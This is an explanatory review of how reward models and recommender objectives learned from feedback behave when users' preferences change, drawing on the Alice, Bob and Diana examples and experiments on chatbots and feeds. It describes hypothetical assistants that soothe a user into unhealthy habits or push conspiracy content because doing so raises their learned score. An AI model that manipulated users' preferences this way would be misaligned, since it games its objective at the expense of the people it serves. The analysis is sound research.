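# Objectives learned from user feedback when users' preferences change

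## Feedback, preferences and welfare

Recommender systems pick the videos, posts or products a person sees online. Companies train these systems and chatbots partly on user feedback, such as ratings, choices and thumbs up or down. Developers use this feedback to estimate a score, called the learned objective, and then adjust the system so that its outputs score higher. This procedure treats users' preferences as fixed, but preferences change, and the system itself can contribute to the change.

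Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with a user named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant can either refuse, as she asked when she was worried about her health and wanted to guard against such requests, or respect her current wishes as an adult and place the order.

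The second half of the case is more troubling. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction during training than urging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and Alice slides into a routine of unhealthy eating, feels no guilt, and is truly satisfied with the result. The Alice who first asked for help would be horrified, and might well call it manipulation. Yet the feedback she gives the company along the way would presumably be very positive.

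### How feedback becomes a score

Recommender systems learn mostly from clicks. The system shows a list, the user picks something, and the company logs the choice. Developers treat engagement (clicks, viewing time and return visits) as a sign that the user got something of value. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models this with two lists of numbers. One list, u, describes the user's preferences at a given moment, and the other, x, describes an item. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. If the first entry stands for comedy and the second for news, a user at (2, 1) gets 2 from a pure comedy clip and 1 from a news bulletin. Nobody observes u, so the company has to infer it from what it showed and what the user chose. Star ratings remove some of this work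 because the user supplies a number that a model can learn to predict directly.

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such marks the developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a single score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

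Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. A score of 8 does not mean that the user is twice as well off as with a score of 4. The formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number can capture them, and that each judgement is independent of who makes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate these conditions.

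The next step is reinforcement learning, the second half of what *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes as the standard approach. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The people who made the comparisons need not be present any more, because the reward model stands in for their judgments.

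The people who provide this feedback are often not users. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators usually judge whether an answer follows the instructions or avoids harm, rather than what they would want for themselves. On this reading, the reward model learns an approximate standard of good assistance, and the word "preference" is a little misleading. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, is more critical, objecting that developers apply the judgements of a few thousand participants to billions of people whose preferences the data never covered. Training on each user's own reactions would close that gap, but every change in the user would then directly affect the objective.

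### From the score to the user's good

Such a score represents what is good for the user only if feedback reveals the user's preferences and satisfying those preferences is good for the user.

The assumption about feedback comes from economics, where preferences inferred from choices are called revealed preferences. In principle, an observer can learn from a person's choices what she wants and even how much she wants it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, a single utility function can represent them. Machine learning researchers also allow for error. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity the probability that she picks the best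 option approaches 1. With two options, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula.

This model allows only for random mistakes, but real mistakes are systematic. Carroll and colleagues collect some of the odd conclusions that follow from taking choices at face value, such as that people prefer clickbait, that a weak chess player is trying to lose, and that someone who had sworn off donuts and then ate one wanted the donut. Learning a person's biases together with her preferences requires some assumption, from outside the data, about how people go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a person who pursues her preferences cannot be distinguished by behaviour alone from one who acts against the opposite preferences, even with a bias towards simpler explanations.

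The other assumption is the preference-satisfaction view of welfare, according to which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. The view appeals to engineers because nobody has to write down a theory of the good life, and the user remains the judge of her own case. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), grants that revealed preferences are practical because they use data a machine can access. But he sees no clear reason to give them authority over what a machine should do, and considers their satisfaction a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives some reasons for doubt: a preference may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adaptive (formed by adjusting to limited options).

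A common proposed solution is to aim at informed preferences, or what the person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. That would help if Alice ordered fast food because she had misread a blood test. It helps much less if she has all the facts and has stopped caring about her health, since her earlier and later preferences are then equally well informed. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to measure welfare when tastes change, and still argue over them.

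The two assumptions are distinct, and either can be false in the case of Alice's order. She may be giving in to a craving that she will disown within the hour, in which case the order is poor evidence of what she prefers. Or the order may reflect what she prefers, but getting it may leave her worse off.

Neither assumption refers to time, and the reward r(A) does not depend on it. Leaving time out in this way is the static-preference assumption. Developers gather comparisons over some period, fit one function to them, and optimise it from then on. Gârbacea gives the example of a novice who becomes an expert and no longer wants the explanations that used to help. Personalisation alone does not remove the assumption, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes, because a personalised assistant takes the currently inferred preferences as its target. A static model is adequate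 for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for short interactions, and find a learned reward unobjectionable in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework. A change in a user's values is unlikely to make a model that ranks explanations of long division less accurate. The assumption is harder to defend for assistants and feeds that people use for months or years.

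### Four reasons why feedback changes

Suppose the logs show that Alice used to reject fast-food suggestions and now accepts them. She may have new information. For example, her doctor may have told her that her condition has cleared up, so she now accepts fast food even though she cares about her health as much as before. Or her tastes may have changed, so that she cares less about her health or enjoys burgers more, even though the facts are the same.

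A third possibility is that only the reporting has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of experiments in which the form of a question altered the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, and their stated preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. If the company behind Alice's assistant replaces a five-star scale with a thumbs-up button, her feedback can change even though her view of burgers hasn't. Some of the change will also be noise, from pressing the wrong button or not paying attention.

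An assistant should act on the doctor's news, ignore the slip of the thumb, and recalibrate when the buttons change. If Alice's tastes change, it is hard to decide which version of Alice the assistant should serve. Current methods do not separate these cases. Everything that affects a person's judgement at that moment, including tastes, beliefs, mood, hunger and bias, goes into the learned objective together. The combination is called the evaluative state, written θ (Carroll and colleagues say "cognitive state"). Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief, or a lack of appetite just after breakfast, should count as a change in what the person fundamentally wants. They also think that separating the parts is very hard and would still leave the designer with value judgements to make. For example, a designer who models beliefs separately must still ensure that the objective does not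 reward the system for making those beliefs less accurate.

An experiment on moral choices gives some idea of how hard the sorting is. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

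Much of this instability was not just carelessness. Participants' answers changed more when they found the comparison hard and when they weighed many features of the patients at once. Bradley–Terry networks fitted to each participant's own answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and inferred decision rules both changed than for those for whom both stayed stable.

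Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, which would make the later answers the better guide. The choices fit both explanations, and the researchers conclude that learning from choices alone will often miss why somebody changed, so designers also need people's reasons. The participants were lay people judging invented cases over a few days, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a real user's preferences would drift over a year, though the ambiguity about why they changed would only grow over that time.

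Changes from any of the four causes can also be divided by whether they would have happened without the system's actions. People's priorities shift anyway as they age, learn and meet other people. An induced preference shift is a change in a user's preferences that would not have happened without the system's actions. The same distinction applies to the other causes. For example, Alice's beliefs may change because her doctor corrects them or because her assistant distorts them, and a new screen layout can alter what she reports. The log doesn't show which changes the system induced, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The distinction also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, since people use therapy chatbots and language tutors in order to change, and many bad habits form without any software.

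### Serving the current preference

An objective learned from feedback may stop serving a user whose preferences change, partly because of the system. The obvious remedy is to collect new feedback often, retrain, and serve whatever the user prefers now. This may be close to right for music or films, because it keeps up with people's changing tastes, does not override their preferences for their supposed good, and does little harm when a recommendation is bad.

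Under the proposal, the assistant always serves the user's latest preference, so it cannot do what Alice originally asked, which was to help her resist a preference she expected to have later. But an assistant that always held her to her first instruction would keep refusing her burgers even after her doctor said she was healthy. Designers can score a whole sequence of events by the user's evaluations at the start, at the end or at each step, and these evaluations can conflict.

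The soothed Alice is a harder problem for the proposal. She now prefers guilt-free fast food, so the rule requires serving it, regardless of where the preference came from. Standard engagement metrics also ignore the origin of preferences. In their work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues remark that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided the user stayed engaged. Retraining may not catch the problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a system has already led someone to want more of the same, new feedback will record that preference and the new objective will reinforce it. This is one route to lock-in, where a system keeps serving, or restores, an earlier preference that the user has changed or would have changed if left alone.

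Better measurement alone would not always resolve these problems. For their analysis, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer has perfect knowledge of every evaluative state a person could reach and of how each of the system's actions would move her between them. In many of their examples, her evaluations in different states still favor different actions, so someone has to decide which evaluation counts. People often help friends who change their minds, mostly in acceptable ways and without a general theory of how to do it. Carroll and colleagues think an assistant might manage something similar.

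## How using a system changes what people want

Using a recommender or chatbot can change what people want, and psychologists had described several ways this can happen long before recommender systems existed. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models three of them mathematically for recommender systems, and the models give different forecasts for the same user.

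### Familiarity, surprise and habituation

People tend to like things more the more often they encounter them, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In 1968 someone attended a course at Oregon State University inside a black bag, and the other students, hostile at first, became friendly. An experiment closer to online shopping showed people pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra showing raised ratings of how attractive a product's proportions were by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Curmei and colleagues consider the effect well established, citing a review of 200 studies, but add that much of this research uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters for people who don't read Japanese, which makes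 it a poor guide to films or news.

Their formula treats tastes and items as lists of numbers, as before:

new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each item moves the user's taste, whether or not the user enjoys it. If a user scores sport at −0.4, a sports clip scores 1 and γ is 0.1, the first clip moves her score to −0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = −0.26. Three more clips move it to −0.13, −0.02 and 0.08, so after four clips she mildly likes sport.

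Enjoyment matters in operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat whatever brought a reward. B. F. Skinner's hungry rats pressed a button increasingly often when pressing it released food and failing to press it brought a small electric shock. In the version that Curmei and colleagues propose for recommenders, the reward is surprise, meaning how much better or worse a clip is than the user expected. A clip that is better than expected moves her taste towards it, and a disappointing one moves her taste away. A person who dislikes sport could therefore come to like it more or less after watching a sports clip, depending on how low her expectations were.

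The evidence for this second effect in recommenders is thin. Curmei and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people chose between two online shops while researchers varied factors such as price, shipping cost and delivery time. A significant fraction of the shoppers followed the inducements, but a shopper who switches to the store with free delivery may still have the same taste in stores. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that behaviourists described behaviour and treated the mind as a black box, so interpreting behaviourists' results as changes in preference requires an extra assumption.

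Hedonic adaptation, in which pleasure or displeasure fades and people return to a baseline, works against both effects. In one experiment, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. Listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it, and viewers' happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These drops may be temporary, since someone who has had enough of a song today may want to hear it next week.

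So a month of sports clips could make the reluctant viewer a fan, put her off further, or leave her where she started. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their formulas will fit data from real recommenders. They treat seeing an item in a list the same as watching it, and they assume that people already have tastes for things they have never seen.

### Ratings pulled towards a prediction

A recommender can also alter what people report. Some sites display a predicted rating next to an item before the user rates it. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that users tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Ratings stayed fairly consistent across different rating scales, so changing the scale may distort feedback less than showing a prediction does.

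Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the site displays a prediction of four and she gives it three and a half. The company records an error of half a star when the true error was a full star, so the system looks more accurate than it is. The company then adds her rating to the data it uses to predict ratings for her and similar viewers, which puts part of the system's mistake into its training data. Cosley and colleagues raise the related worry that people who want to push an item's score up or down could exploit the effect.

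Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards a number seen beforehand. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how anchoring affects preferences at the time of consumption. Two of them surveyed people about television programmes. The researchers found that the effect was continuous and linear over a range of distortions in the predicted rating, so a prediction twice as far off would pull ratings about twice as far.

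A rating alone cannot show whether the viewer enjoyed the programme more or only wrote down a higher number, although the title of that work refers to preferences. One way to find out would be to hide the predictions afterwards and see which programmes people chose. Without such a test, anchoring is firm evidence that people's reporting changed but weak evidence that their tastes did. The damage to a learned objective is similar either way, because the training data contain only the number.

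### When liking feeds on itself

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out what would happen if people moved towards content they like and away from content they dislike, a pattern known as biased assimilation. The user's taste p and the item q are lists of numbers as before, but scaled to length 1, so that the squares of the entries add up to 1. Their product p · q, called the affinity, also serves as the user's rating. After each recommendation her taste changes in two steps:

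p̃ = p + η (p · q) q

new p = p̃ / ‖p̃‖

The first line adds some of the item to her taste, in proportion to how much she liked it and to a step size η. The second divides the result by its length, ‖p̃‖, to bring it back to length 1.

A user starts at (0.8, 0.6), where the first entry is her taste for comedy and the second is her taste for news. The system shows her a pure comedy clip, (1, 0), and η is 0.5. Her affinity for the clip is 0.8, so the first line adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her comedy entry and gives (1.2, 0.6). Dividing this vector by its length, √(1.44 + 0.36) ≈ 1.34, gives her new taste, (0.894, 0.447). Her affinity for comedy has risen from 0.80 to about 0.89.

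A second comedy clip adds 0.5 × 0.894 = 0.447 to the first entry, which gives (1.342, 0.447). Dividing by the new length, about 1.41, makes her taste (0.949, 0.316). Her affinity for news has now fallen from 0.60 to 0.45 to 0.32, although the system has never shown her any news. This happens because rescaling keeps the length at 1, so she can't come to like comedy more without liking something else less, though a real person might well be able to.

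The ratio of her news entry to her comedy entry goes from 0.75 to 0.50 to 0.33, shrinking by a factor of 1 + η = 1.5 each time. For any item shown over and over, the general rule is:

1/(p_t · q)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/(p_0 · q)² − 1)

Here p_0 is the starting taste and p_t is the taste after t showings. Dean and Morgenstern derive the exponent −2t in their proof but write −t for a constant step size in the proposition. The −t is evidently a slip, since only −2t reproduces the figures above.

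This convergence makes high ratings easy to obtain. If the user's affinity for an item starts at 0.1, showing it ten times with the same step size raises her affinity above 0.98. The system needs very little information about her. It only has to find an item she reacts to positively, which it can do by showing one item for a while and switching to a contrasting one if her reaction is negative. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these dynamics favour systems that learn very little about users and change them to suit the available content. Whether a real system would learn to do this depends on what its developers train it to maximise.

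If a user's affinity for an item is negative, seeing the item moves her taste away from it, and if the system keeps showing it, her taste ends up as its exact opposite. So the person who dislikes sport would dislike it more after every clip, whereas under the mere-exposure formula she would like it after four. Both formulas rest on effects that psychologists take seriously, but here they predict changes in opposite directions.

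In Dean and Morgenstern's model, personalisation also affects the range of tastes in a whole population, because each user moves towards the item that the system picked for her. If a catalogue has 50 items and the system keeps showing each of a million users her favourite, they end up with at most 50 distinct tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. In earlier work, Hązła and colleagues applied the same kind of update to people who all see the same content, and found that they split into two opposed camps.

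Real users may not behave this way. Curmei and colleagues argue that designers should distrust any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, because real observations are unlikely to match it. They also cite audits in which recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own. Dean and Morgenstern mention that boredom pushes people away from whatever they have just had too much of, but their model leaves it out. The model is best read as showing what would happen if liking something made people like it even more and nothing counteracted that effect.

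### Holding a taste still

Dean and Morgenstern then consider a different goal, recommending things the user likes without changing her taste. They score each step by p_t · p_0, the agreement between her present and starting tastes, which is 1 if her taste has not changed.

The natural approach of always showing the item closest to a user's starting taste fails unless some item matches that taste exactly, because her taste drifts towards the item and stays there. The user who started at (0.8, 0.6) and sees only comedy ends up at (1, 0), where her agreement with her starting taste is 0.8. The system then loses 0.2 on every further step.

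The proposed solution is to mix items at random so that their pulls on the user's taste cancel. Suppose the catalogue also contains a clip at (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly news with a little comedy. At the start she likes it exactly as much as pure comedy, with an affinity of 0.8, but it lies on the other side of her taste from pure comedy. One comedy clip moves her to (0.894, 0.447), as before. Her affinity for the news clip is then 0.68, and seeing it moves her to about (0.79, 0.62), close to where she began.

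To find the right mix in general, Dean and Morgenstern multiply each item's list by itself to form a table of numbers, q qᵀ, and average these tables, weighting each by the probability of showing its item. Under their conditions, the user's taste settles with high probability in the direction that the resulting matrix stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The designer chooses probabilities that make this direction match the starting taste. In the example, showing each clip half the time works because the matrix stretches the starting taste, (0.8, 0.6), by a factor of 0.64 and the direction at right angles to it by 0.36.

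The conditions are fairly demanding. The catalogue has to surround the user's taste, so a site with only comedy could not keep this user's taste in place. The system must not rely too heavily on items far from her taste. The step size must also shrink over time, meaning that people become harder to influence as they consume more. With a constant step size, each new item keeps shifting her taste and it never settles.

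The system also has to measure the user's starting taste, but each clip it shows to do so changes the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that ratings of sufficiently varied items contain enough information to recover the starting taste, at least locally (to tell it apart from others close to it). They leave designing a method that can handle noisy ratings to future work.

Keeping the user's taste fixed means accepting lower ratings. Her affinity for what she sees stays around 0.8 with the balanced mix, whereas an endless supply of comedy would move it towards 1. It is also not obvious that her starting taste should be protected from every change, including changes she would welcome. Dean and Morgenstern's model doesn't allow her taste to change for reasons of her own, though they suggest adding this.

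### How much people change anyway

Any claim that a system changed its users has to account for changes that would have happened without it. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, people changed some of their answers within two weeks, although no recommender was involved. A company that compared a user's choices in January and March would find differences even if its product had no effect on her.

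The researchers also fitted a simple decision rule to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less these rules agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and of their fitted rules. Of the 404 participants, 153 were unstable on both. A median split always labels about half the participants unstable on each measure, so this number doesn't estimate how common instability is. But this group did keep changing how much weight they gave to the patients' characteristics, and models trained on one of their sessions made more errors as time passed, in three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues tested.

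An earlier study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had found similar instability worth investigating, but it had fewer than 50 participants. The larger study also has a weakness, because only 404 of its 1,410 participants gave valid answers in three or more sessions. Those who dropped out or failed the attention checks may well have been less consistent than those who stayed.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

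Random assignment deals with this background drift, because the drift affects every group alike. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to study chatbots that act like friends. They trained a steering vector, which is a pattern that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's internal activity, for the openly available language model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector made the chatbot warm, humorous, and inclined to express emotions and claim lived experience, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal.

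The researchers made five versions of a chatbot, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

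After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others had risen by 0.19. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have measured an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained by the twentieth session.

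A change in reporting is unlikely to explain this. Both groups used the same scale for the same number of sessions, so any general drift in how people used it should cancel out. Participants also rated the two kinds of chatbot as about equally helpful, and the small difference stayed stable over the month. The result therefore looks like real habituation, at least to this style of conversation. The growing appeal of the reserved chatbots would be consistent with the mere-exposure effect, but the experiment did not test for it.

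Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. They measured wanting mainly by how sad participants felt each week when their conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots, and it rose over the month in every condition, more steeply with the friendlier chatbots. Much of the rise came in the last week, so part of it may reflect participants' approaching loss of daily access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by their chatbots.

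To get evidence that did not depend on self-reports, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye. Of those who had used a chatbot for a month, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had one conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the length of use may not explain the difference. On average, the rate of saying goodbye did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

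The strongest evidence of a changed preference is that, after four weeks, participants with relationship-seeking chatbots were more interested in seeking AI companionship than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was 5.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjustment for their answers at the start. Participants were asked what they wanted from then on, not how they judged one chat, and random assignment means that the chatbot's manner caused the difference. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

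Even so, participants may never act on the intentions they reported in the survey. The experiment also compared two kinds of chatbot, so it identifies the shift caused by friendliness but does not measure the inaction baseline, which is what participants would have wanted after a month without a chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues found that 45% of participants came to like their chatbot more and want it more, while 18% came to like it less and want it less. About 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For people who also discussed emotional matters, the figure was one in 11. These results are less certain than the group averages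 because they depend on trends fitted to each person's answers.

The researchers found no improvement in health or loneliness that might justify the extra demand for the friendly chatbots. After a month, relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots led to the same emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05), and to no detectable difference in social health. Friendly conversations briefly improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than reserved ones, but this gain shrank over the month.

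Participants' beliefs also changed. Those with relationship-seeking chatbots rated them about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. This makes the finding about future companionship harder to interpret. Someone may want an AI companion because her tastes have changed or because she now believes that a chatbot can be a friend. Both are part of her evaluative state, and the two can't be distinguished from the survey answers.

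### Feeds and political opinion

Experiments on feeds have mostly measured political opinion, which is easier to survey than taste in videos and matters more to the public. A person can change her opinion about a war or a politician without changing what she wants from her feed.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found limited effects on attitudes and no detectable polarisation. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average before the surveys, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations radicalises the typical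 viewer, but they can't rule out effects that build up over months.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people using X during that year's US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to move posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in participants' feeds. Increasing or reducing exposure to these posts had a small effect, shifting participants' feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale of warmth. The researchers detected no difference in the effect between supporters of the two parties. This change in feelings doesn't establish that anyone came to want more hostile posts.

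*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm as the company ran it, whereas the previous study altered the feed to single out one kind of post. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

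Switching it on had several effects. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were:

- 5.2 percentage points less likely to reduce their use of X;
- 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
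- 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Gauthier and colleagues found that over seven weeks the algorithm shifted people's opinions on policy and current events, combined across all questions, by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). They found no significant change in which party people identified with or in their hostility to the other side. About 15% of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time, which probably makes these estimates too low.

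Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinion, even though this half of the experiment had more participants (about 3,760, compared with about 1,200 in the other). Similarly, in a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The X experiment suggests that feed algorithms may have already influenced users' opinions before these studies switched them off, and that the influence lasted afterward. The two groups of X users may also have differed from the start, because those who began on the chronological feed were a minority who were not using the default.

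The accounts people follow appear to explain part of this effect. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and the share of people following conservative accounts rose from 8.0% to 11.7% among those who switched it on. The share hardly changed among those who switched it off. Once someone follows an account, its posts keep appearing in her chronological feed even if she turns the algorithm off. This changes what she reads, likes and shares, and a company that trains on this behaviour may take it as evidence of her tastes. But the additional accounts would be enough to change her behaviour even if her tastes stayed the same.

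## Which moment's evaluation the objective uses

When a system changes its user's preferences, she may evaluate the same product differently at the end than she did at the start. A training objective has to use her evaluations from some point in that process. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the example of Alice and her diet, built a framework for stating the options precisely.

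### Adding the user to the model

The framework extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard reinforcement learning model of a system that acts over several steps. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the system can face), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the optimisation horizon.

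A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the states of the world outside the user's head, such as what Alice has ordered;
- Θ, the evaluative states the user could be in;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the user to θ′ after action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each evaluative state θ.

The transition rule covers the world and the user together because one action can change both. Soothing Alice, however, may change only θ and leave her kitchen as it was. Because each version of Alice has a separate reward function, the model can use any version's function to evaluate any step, including steps she lives through in another frame of mind. For example, it can represent how Alice, while worried, feels about a future week in which she eats burgers contentedly.

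Adding θ to the state and letting a single reward function depend on it doesn't remove the need to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues point out that the natural way to do this is to score each step by the user's evaluative state at that step, which already makes the choice. It also ignores the evaluative state she has reached by the end of the step. Once a designer has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary MDP can represent the problem, provided its states record the full history. The DR-MDP is useful before that, when the designer is still comparing rules.

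A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all the steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every evaluative state the user could reach. Different scores alone don't make a problem ambiguous. For example, if worried Alice gives a check-up 5 points and contented Alice gives it 50, but both rank booking it above everything else the assistant could do, the assistant can book it.

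### Three ways to score Bob's feed

Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state, so he can evaluate the system's actions from either state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to a step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. Natural Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, and influenced Bob would want to see them even after he had stopped believing them. No policy satisfies both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

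The three simplest objectives differ only in the subscript of R:

Real-time reward = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Initial reward = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Final reward = Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Each sum runs from step t = 0 to step H − 1. Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences Bob has when that step begins. Initial reward scores every step by his preferences at the start, and final reward scores every step by his preferences at the end.

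Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

| Objective | Do nothing | Show conspiracies at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Initial reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Final reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Under real-time reward, Bob objects once and then approves for as long as the influence lasts. Influencing him scores −100 over one step, against 10 for leaving him alone, and 0 against 20 over two steps. From three steps on, influencing him scores higher, and each further step adds 90 points to the lead. The horizon affects other kinds of influence differently. Under final reward, influencing him scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10, because Bob gives his verdict after he has been converted. Initial reward is the only one of the three under which leaving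 him alone scores higher at every horizon.

Someone committed to real-time reward could accept the result, because Bob gains more than he loses if the numbers are right. This defence assumes that the scores of natural and influenced Bob are on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Another defence is that −100 understates natural Bob's objection, which should grow with the number of steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could strengthen his objection again, and so on without end.

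They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once she is exercising and energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and will resent it. Many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob. But Bob's and Diana's cases have identical states, actions, transitions and payoffs, so any formula that uses only these will recommend the same policy in both.

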